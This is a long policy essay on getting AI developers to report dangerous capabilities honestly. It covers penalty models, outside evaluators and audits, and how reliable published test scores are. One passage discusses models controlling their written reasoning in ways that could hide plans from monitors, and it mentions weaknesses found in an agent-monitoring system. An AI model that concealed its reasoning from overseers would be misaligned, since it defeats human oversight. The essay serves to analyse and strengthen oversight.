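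Staff may be the most important of these pressures, because they can know about a hidden result when no outsider suspects it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks out is

p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 50 people, p is about 64%, and a penalty of $115 million is enough to make the hypothetical developer report. With five people, p falls below 10%, and the penalty has to be about $1.9 billion. A company that wants to hide a result therefore has a strong reason to let few people see it. The 64% estimate is probably too high, because people who see their colleagues keep quiet may do the same.

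Legal protection for whistleblowers could make a big difference in small groups. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who disclose catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. If protections like these raised each person's chance of speaking out from 2% to 5%, p for a group of five would rise to 23%, and the penalty needed would fall to about $680 million.

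### When silence counts as bad news

A regulator might not need to penalize silence if outsiders already assumed the worst about silent firms. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argue that firms with good results will publish them until only the firms with the worst results stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

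Suppose each developer's model has a danger score, the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100, and developers can withhold their scores but can't falsify them. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume each model scores 50, the average. Developers with scores below 50 then gain by publishing. The average score among those who stay silent is now 75, so developers with scores below 75 publish too. The average among the remaining silent developers rises to 87.5, and the process continues until outsiders treat silence as a score of 100.

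If customers and regulators treat a silent developer as though it had reported the worst possible finding, the developer gains nothing by hiding its result, because it bears the burden of a bad report anyway.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why unravelling can stop before all firms disclose. When outsiders can't tell which firms have a result, firms with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for firms with none.

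The same danger scores show how much this matters. Let λ be the chance that a developer has a result. Developers publish scores below some cut-off and withhold scores above it. At the cut-off, a developer is indifferent, because outsiders' estimate of a silent developer's score equals its own. Solving for this point gives

cut-off = 100 × (1 − √(1 − λ))/λ

If outsiders think that half of all developers have a result, developers withhold every score above a cut-off of about 59. If they think 90% do, the cut-off rises to 76. Even at 99%, it is only 91, so developers still withhold the most dangerous 9% of results.

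Outsiders know that large AI developers test for common dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. If a system card left out a well-known hacking test, readers would probably notice and wonder why. They would not notice a missing test that a team had invented for internal use, because they would not have heard of it. A legal duty to run specified tests would bring λ close to 100% for those tests, but not for others.

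Unravelling also requires results that a developer can't fake, but a weak test can produce a falsely reassuring score. In the original argument, buyers are suspicious because a bad product would hurt them. A company that buys an AI model to write software may not care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Most of the potential victims are not customers, so customers are unlikely to punish silence enough, and a regulator would have to do it.

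It could refuse to approve any model whose developer had not supplied evidence that others can check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested a similar rule on AI agents. A trader agent proposed trades to a risk-manager agent, which rejected borderline trades unless the trader supplied specific claims that it could audit. When the trader could not supply claims, approvals collapsed, even though many of the borderline trades complied with the rules and were just within 8% of the risk limits. When the trader could supply them, approvals recovered and the risk manager still approved few bad trades.

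An experiment with two prompted language models is weak evidence of how companies would behave. But it illustrates how assuming that silent developers are hiding something also hurts developers that have safe models but can't prove it. Small developers, which can least afford thorough testing, would probably suffer most.

### Proving what the developer knew

The theory of self-reporting assumes that the person reporting knows what happened. It can allow for chance, since Kaplow and Shavell note that their analysis also covers a firm that takes precautions against spills and reports any that occur. But a firm can observe a spill, whereas a developer reporting a dangerous capability is usually judging what a model could do in someone else's hands, based on tests that may have been too easy or too hard.

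This makes concealment harder to prove. Suppose that an ability comes to light with probability p, and that the regulator can then prove with probability e that the developer knew about it. The developer bears C whenever the ability comes to light, but it pays F only if the regulator also has the proof. It reports if C ≤ pC + peF, so the penalty must satisfy

F ≥ C(1 − p)/(pe)

At a detection probability of 50%, the penalty needed was $200 million. If the regulator can prove concealment in only a quarter of the cases that come to light, the penalty needed rises to $800 million. Suppose also that the developer thinks there is only a 40% chance that its model has the ability. The chance that anyone will discover the ability then falls from 50% to 20%, because it may not exist, and the penalty needed to make the developer report that possibility rises to $3.2 billion.

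Standards of proof thus affect reporting as much as the size of a fine does. SB 53's good-faith exemption lowers e, because a developer that hid its doubts can claim it never had them. Regulators can raise e by requiring developers to keep test logs, record staff disagreements about a rating, and have a named executive certify the result.

A more drastic solution is strict liability, which would penalise any developer whose report understated its model's abilities, whether or not the developer knew. Polinsky and Shavell note that strict liability is easier to apply than a rule based on fault, because the authority needs to establish only the harm and not whether the violator behaved properly.

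Strict liability would also reduce the incentive for strategic ignorance. The hypothetical developer had a 30% chance of finding a dangerous ability, so testing and reporting honestly would cost it $60 million on average. Suppose that a dangerous ability has a 10% chance of being detected, and that the penalty is $1.8 billion whether the developer knew or not. If the developer doesn't test, it has a 3% chance (30% × 10%) of an exposure that would cost $2 billion, including the penalty, which also averages $60 million. A slightly larger penalty would make testing cheaper, even including the price of the tests.

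This calculation assumes that an ability is equally likely to be discovered whether or not the developer has tested for it. If testing leaves evidence that makes the ability easier to discover, developers that skip testing need to face a larger penalty, as Pfaff and Sanchirico recommended.

The drawback is that a developer that tested thoroughly but missed the ability would face the same $1.8 billion penalty as one that lied. Kaplow and Shavell found an extreme version of this problem when they allowed for errors in examinations. With the right incentives, everyone who is guilty confesses, so the authority punishes only innocent people for false reports. They concluded that it may then be best to reduce the penalties, although self-reporting keeps its advantages.

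Very large penalties could ruin an AI developer for an honest mistake, which is a serious objection to them. Testers can't prove that a model lacks an ability, and outsiders with a better method may later find one that the tests missed. A developer facing that risk might report every model as dangerous, which would give the regulator little useful information, or refuse to release safe models.

### Partial reports and imperfect audits

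A developer also has choices between full honesty and complete silence. It can admit that a model is somewhat dangerous and leave out the worst results. Evans and colleagues built a model of such partial reporting for pollution. A firm pays α for every unit of emissions it reports and β for every unreported unit that an audit reveals. Audits take place with probability p, and they are imprecise, so an audit may reveal more or less than the firm really emitted. The firm chooses the size of its report so that

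α = pβ × (chance that an audit would reveal more than the firm reported)

Suppose that β is $4 and the audit probability is 50%. If α, the burden on honest reports, is $1, the firm will report an amount such that an audit would have an even chance of finding more. If α rises to $1.50, the firm reports less, and an audit would find more than it reported three times in four. Once α reaches $2, the firm reports nothing.

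In the model of Evans and colleagues, the regulator should charge less for reported emissions when the report itself does more to reduce the damage. If a report makes the emissions harmless, the regulator should charge nothing, and occasional audits will be enough to keep firms honest. If the report does nothing to reduce the damage, the regulator should set the charge so high that no firm reports, and rely on audits and fines.

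Dangerous capabilities are in between. A warning that a new model can break into hardened browsers gives software companies time to repair their products, but it doesn't protect the model from theft. People who favour separating reports from consequences tend to emphasise the warning, while those who favour keeping the consequences think the safeguards do most of the good.

A capability threshold creates a stronger incentive to understate than a charge on each unit of pollution does. If a model is just above the threshold, a small understatement saves the developer the entire $200 million. Small understatements are also the hardest for a regulator to prove, because they may be no larger than the normal variation between two runs of the same test.

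Developers can also make themselves harder to catch. *Audit Evasion* analyses a regulated party that can work to make audits less effective. The regulator's best response is usually to audit at random and share the cost of fixing any problems found. Fixed schedules are better only if evasion doesn't work very well and the party can't afford to fix the problem alone. Under this approach, a government might pay part of the cost of securing a dangerous AI model. That would reduce C but might be hard to defend to taxpayers when the developer is one of the richest companies in the world.

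A system that successfully encourages reporting should also reduce evasion. Rablen and Samuel describe later work by Innes, which found that firms spend less on avoiding detection under self-reporting. A firm that intends to report has no reason to pay to hide.

Most of this theory assumes many small firms, but a few large companies build the most advanced AI models. Rablen and Samuel studied markets with few competitors. They found that firms there report under the same condition as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, but that self-reporting does not always lead them to take more care. If an audit costs the same for firms of any size, a regulator in a concentrated market does best to audit less often with self-reporting than without it, and firms spend less on preventing harm. Self-reporting still benefits society overall in their model, because enforcement costs less and the market produces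 more.

Saving on enforcement is a weak reason for self-reporting in AI, because a regulator with a handful of large developers to oversee could examine every important model if it had the necessary access and expertise. These examinations would also encourage honest reporting more than most increases in fines would. If they raised the probability of detection from 10% to 90%, the penalty needed to make the hypothetical developer report would fall from $1.8 billion to $22 million.

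## The view that outsiders should do the measuring

Some people would not base a costly decision on a developer's word, however large the penalty for lying. A penalty can deter a developer from hiding what it knows, but the developer also chooses the test, how much effort to put into it and how to word the result. It can use any of these choices to make a model look safer without producing a finding that someone could later uncover.

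Suppose the hypothetical developer's model has a 2% chance of completing a certain cyberattack on each attempt. Testers have only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed if they give it five attempts, but an 87% chance if they give it 100. A developer that allows five attempts and sees no successes can truthfully report that result. A regulator could fix the number of attempts, but the developer would still choose the prompts, the tools and the time limit, and no penalty schedule can cover every such choice in advance.

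Outside evaluators are government institutes, auditors or research groups that independently test models or check developers' claims. They can make those choices themselves. They lose nothing if a release is delayed, so they have less reason to want a low score, and the developer can no longer avoid a bad result by not running a test. Tax authorities use outside reports in a similar way, because people hide far less of their income when employers or banks report it separately. Developers with safe models could benefit too, since customers and regulators have more reason to believe a reassuring score from an evaluator that gains nothing by it.

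### Testing before release and inside the company

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. The developer provides access, the government body runs its own tests and passes on its findings, and the developer decides how to respond. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, does similar work. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations in 2026 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

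Outside evaluators often have little time with a model. Some get more than 20 working days, while others get less than a week or no access before release. A longer evaluation lets them design tests for that model and repeat the ones that go wrong, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release. Any pre-release test also comes late if the developer's staff have already been using the model for months.

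Embedded evaluators could start earlier because they work inside the company, where they can examine unreleased models, read internal documents and question staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, championed the idea in an essay on 12 September 2026 and named METR as a suitable evaluator, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

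METR had already tried something close to this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything, which would help with models that a developer keeps for its own staff. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found new weaknesses.

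### Audits in Illinois and under the White House Accord

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, resembles the laws in California and New York but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

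The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must also have access to the materials it needs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The developer must keep the report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found no explicit right for the state to see an unredacted copy.

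Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper says the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's provisions on safety frameworks. Skadden says the auditor checks compliance with the Act more broadly and also assesses the developer's internal controls. On either reading, the auditor mainly compares what the developer did with what it had to do or promised to do. That should catch a developer that skipped a test or misreported a score. But if the framework promised only five attempts, an auditor could confirm that the developer made five and find it compliant. The auditor can recommend improvements but has no duty to measure the model.

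Annual audits are also slow compared with releases. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, so an auditor on a yearly schedule would probably have reviewed that decision months after the release.

At the federal level, developers have made a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Infosecurity Magazine describes as having four layers:

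- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

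In early December, according to Reuters, the companies agreed with the administration that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would put the controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Under the Accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to share them with a regulator or the public. A board that learns a test was weak can order a better one, but outsiders may never know about the weak test.

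### Staff who can contradict a report

Auditors can miss a problem, such as a test that a manager cancelled, because they don't know to ask about it. Employees may know, and whistleblower laws are meant to make it safer for them to say so. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. Staff can also use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's approach as stronger than California's and notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

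California gives employees a stronger remedy against retaliation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees there can sue and recover their legal fees, while only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. An employee who fears losing a well-paid job may care more about the right to sue than about monthly updates.

Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate concealment. They can reveal a hidden score or a decision not to test, but not an ability that nobody in the company has noticed.

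### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outsider can learn a great deal about a developer without being able to show the public much of it. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up its own development could acquire dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

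The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes long extracts from METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents on how far AI could do research by itself. It also interviewed key staff about 15 times, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data, so METR relied partly on their work.

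On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times the earlier pace or as high as 3 times.

The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this number very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these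 estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity differs from a whole company's speed.

METR also gave reasons why its main estimate might be wrong. The index consists mostly of tasks with easily verified answers, so it may overstate broader progress, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. But recent growth may still be speeding up. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its view several times during the project and was not confident in this conclusion.

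Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

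Readers can see METR's conclusions, the estimate from the index, a summary of the data it used and a table of the important evidence that it could or could not discuss, but they can't check how METR arrived at 80% or read its analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted. The index is also hard to check, because the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

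Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. These are good reasons not to publish the details, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a government that can protect secrets.

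METR's access also let it check one of Anthropic's earlier reports. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. After reading the public report, a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL. This doesn't show that Anthropic deliberately misled anyone. Anthropic had already given a figure of 1.7 in a later system card, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

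The measurement could still harm Anthropic's interests. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. METR could publish an estimate but had no authority to decide that the threshold applied. McCandlish promised a separate report from Anthropic on where the company stood.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have welcomed evidence that its research was speeding up, so the case does not prove that invited evaluators can freely publish bad news. The criticism of the August report is better evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic had less to gain from it.

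### Dependence, capacity and leaks

The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR was unusually open about this dependence after its study of four developers. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

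METR stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluations for approval. METR has also criticised a company whose cooperation it needs. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence.

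Donors can fund outside evaluators in place of developers, but they can't buy them access to unreleased models. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably pay for much of that use if it had to. In the Illinois audits, the law guarantees access, but the developer pays the auditor. An auditor that hopes to be rehired may be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately once the firms they audited no longer chose and paid them.

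Evaluators also lack staff and computing power. METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at one company, and it relied heavily on that company's researchers. An outside team that knows a model less well than its developer may draw out less of the model's ability, and the low score would then give false reassurance from an independent source. *Trust but Verify* calls on California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. The pool of experts is small, as the paper's own list of contributors illustrates. One now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives developers' reports.

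One reply is that outsiders can choose the tests and have the developer's engineers run them under supervision, which makes better use of the developer's skill and computers. But the outsiders then have to be able to tell when the engineers aren't trying hard.

Outside measurement also puts secrets at risk, because every evaluator with access is another target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run AI models and spent about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (2026). In May, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR (2026) believes that they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and the stolen key worked only for public models. METR (2026) had explained in February that it assigns information to six levels of confidentiality and limits who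 can see the most sensitive material. The incidents are a stronger argument against giving many small organisations full access than against outside measurement in general.

### Evaluators that can advise but not block

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but it would not "approve or block deployments." Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

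Supporters want to avoid a licensing system, in which officials could hold up useful models because of a mistaken test or political pressure. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, arguing that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would prevent such a system, while the classified process in a Trump executive order could turn into compulsory permits. An agency without a veto may also learn more, because a developer has less reason to withhold its best model or argue over every test if the evaluator can't stop a release.

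Opponents reply that a finding protects nobody unless someone acts on it, an objection they also make to confidential reporting. If a developer ignored CAISI's advice, the main pressure on it might come from lawsuits, because a written warning would help victims prove that the developer knew about the danger.

Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's proposal a serious starting point but argues that million-dollar fines are far too small. He argues that even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough by themselves, and that the government must be able to force compliance. The proposal leaves unclear what would happen if CAISI judged a model too dangerous to release. A federal law would also depend on the administration in office to enforce it, and if the administration didn't, states that had given up their own rules could not step in.

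## How accurate are developers' published test results?

The case for outside measurement is stronger if developers' own figures are wrong. Those figures can be wrong regardless of the developer's intentions, because the same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. A published score is a good guide to a dangerous capability only if the testers drew out the model's full ability and the tasks resemble the harm in question.

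### How the set-up changes the score

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is then about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both numbers are correct. The 89% figure is the better guide to what an attacker could do if they can see at once whether a piece of hacking code works, because they can discard the failures. The 20% figure is closer for someone following a model's laboratory advice, who may not learn for weeks that it was wrong.

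The calculation works for one task but not for an average over many. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the other four also averages 20%, but giving it ten attempts doesn't raise its score. Readers therefore need both the average success rate and the number of tasks solved at least once. The security company Irregular gave both when it tested OpenAI's Astra on ten long cyberattack exercises. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten exercises at least once, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is also a score over several attempts, because the model gets full credit for a software flaw if any of five attempts ends in a complete takeover.

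A test score can change several-fold depending only on how many attempts the model is allowed. Google DeepMind originally allowed one attempt on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Test results also depend on how much time and which tools the model gets. When OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could break into a hardened browser, they gave it the source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra needed 29 hours to produce a working attack, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. They then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

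Refusals also lower scores, because developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a declined question counts as a wrong answer unless the testers correct for it. OpenAI reports scores with and without this correction for four tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would need to make a known biological weapon. The thresholds in the last column come from the scores of human experts.

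| Test | Score as answered | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, which experts seldom write down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra scores above or below the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive replies. Without those 16 questions, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's 90% is the score if all 16 are counted as correct. It is a deliberately cautious upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of them wrong.

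This correction also raises a model's score when it refuses more often, even if its abilities haven't improved. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's biology results to its safety training.

Testers can avoid the problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI used one for its more advanced biology tests. It scored higher than the standard version on predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 versus 0.42) but lower on predicting how mutations change a protein (0.35 versus 0.40). Differences this small may be noise, or the extra training may have changed more than the refusals.

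### What developers reported in 2025

A test of the helpful-only version estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards, while a test of the finished product estimates what an ordinary user can get from it. If a developer publishes only a low score for the finished product, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or just refuses to share it. A model that just refuses needs much better protection against theft.

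In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI reviewed what six companies had published about their safety evaluations. They found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, had no common methods or definitions, and often described their results too vaguely for policymakers to use.

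OpenAI reported its results best, giving detailed figures for both versions of its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version still refused, and it published no results with safeguards on. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model on data of their choice. Meta summed up its chemical and biological testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models it described as running "without guardrails" still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators supplied little of the missing information, because they too mostly tested models with safeguards on.

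Bowen and colleagues also ran a small demonstration, which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) summarises. They had no access to versions of the models that never refuse, so they measured four models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have rated the two models about equally dangerous. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that their cut-offs for sorting the models were arbitrary, so the demonstration illustrates a method and does not rate the models' safety.

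In reports from the first half of 2025, developers also did little to explain how they reached reassuring conclusions despite their models' high scores. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly exhausted, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below its threshold, or what result would have put it above.

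Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. It supported this with scores on six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the pass marks on its tests meant or which tests determined its judgment. For one set of three hacking exercises, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had passed two of them. Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, though it too did not say what scores would have changed that conclusion.

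Outside testers sometimes got much higher scores than developers did. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model probably still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. These cases were noticed because the weakness was unusually visible, so we can't tell from them how large the typical error was.

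### What has changed in recent system cards

OpenAI addresses several of these complaints in its report on Astra. It gives a threshold for each biology test, explains where most of the thresholds come from, and states how the results led to the rating. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology because it passed three of the four thresholds in the table above, but not as Critical because it passed none of the four for more advanced work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two versions with safeguards and two without production filters, one of which was helpful-only. Bowen and colleagues had found in 2025 that this kind of access was missing.

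The thresholds for the more advanced tests are still largely a matter of opinion. OpenAI based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says three of them are difficult to set, and it expects to change them. Readers can check that a score of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.75, but they can't check whether a model scoring 0.75 would be dangerous and one scoring 0.70 would not.

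Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, gives less guidance on what would cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. In one exercise, teams of people worked with the model on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan, with this or any earlier model, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic does not say how high the numbers would have to be to change it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 partly answers this by showing what kind of improvement would matter, though not how much would be needed. It explains that the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic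 had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

Developers' tests may also still fail to bring out a model's full abilities. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences, it allowed the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Those tokens would cost a customer about $50, less than a skilled biologist earns in an hour, and the human participants had two to three hours for the task. Without scores at several budgets, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a larger budget would have improved the model's results. Anthropic disclosed no outside test of the model's chemical or biological abilities, and as few as three experts judged how much it could help with chemical weapons.

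In a November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind defined its thresholds as levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures." Under that definition, a low score from a model that is still refusing questions can't establish that the model is below the threshold. Google's current model, Gemini 4, should be judged the same way.

### Two figures for the same model

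The most direct way to check a developer's figure is to compare it with an outsider's figure for the same model. The table shows four such pairs. For Astra, both figures come from OpenAI's system card.

| Model and ability | Developer's result | Outside result | Known differences in set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 (METR) | Same tasks, better elicitation by METR |
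| Astra, virology troubleshooting | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct | 57.8% (SecureBio) | SecureBio left out refused questions and tested a pre-release version with production filters off |
| Astra, control over its written reasoning | 60.9% | 93% (UK AI Security Institute) | OpenAI's figure covers only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| Astra, attacks on hardened software | Broke into a browser and an operating system | No success against fully hardened targets (Irregular) | OpenAI allowed web access and many agents; Irregular's tests had no public internet access |

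The virology scores are closer when refusals are treated the same way. OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, and by that method OpenAI's result would be 55.8 ÷ 92.7, or about 60%. That is about two percentage points above SecureBio's result, or about seven questions. A model's score could easily vary by that much between runs, so SecureBio's result supports OpenAI's figure.

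OpenAI and the UK institute both measured how well Astra follows instructions about the form of its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that controls its reasoning well could hide a plan from anyone monitoring it. Both testers found that control weakens as the reasoning gets longer, which may explain much of the gap between their results, since OpenAI's figure excludes short passages. They also agree on the direction of change from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 16.1% in OpenAI's test and 48% in the institute's. But someone who read only OpenAI's figure for Astra would have a very different impression of the model from someone who read only the institute's.

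Irregular, an outside tester, found less hacking ability in Astra than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, which used real software and hardware. Some of those it solved required previously unknown flaws, but it solved none of the seven hardest. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, it would have had a weaker case for rating Astra Critical. A low score from an outside tester can therefore be as misleading as a low score from the developer.

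These comparisons show no sign that OpenAI understated Astra's abilities. But the sample favours OpenAI, because the company chose its outside testers, published their results in its own report, and had already given the model its highest rating for hacking.

Agreement between two figures also means little if they share a source. Anthropic estimated that its progress was 1.88 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). METR's figure of 1.9 is close, but METR worked from Anthropic's own index and included a later model. METR also did its own assessment of Mythos 5.2 and thought, though with uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research. Extracts quoted by Mowshowitz show that METR based this partly on results Anthropic gave it. METR tested an early version, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

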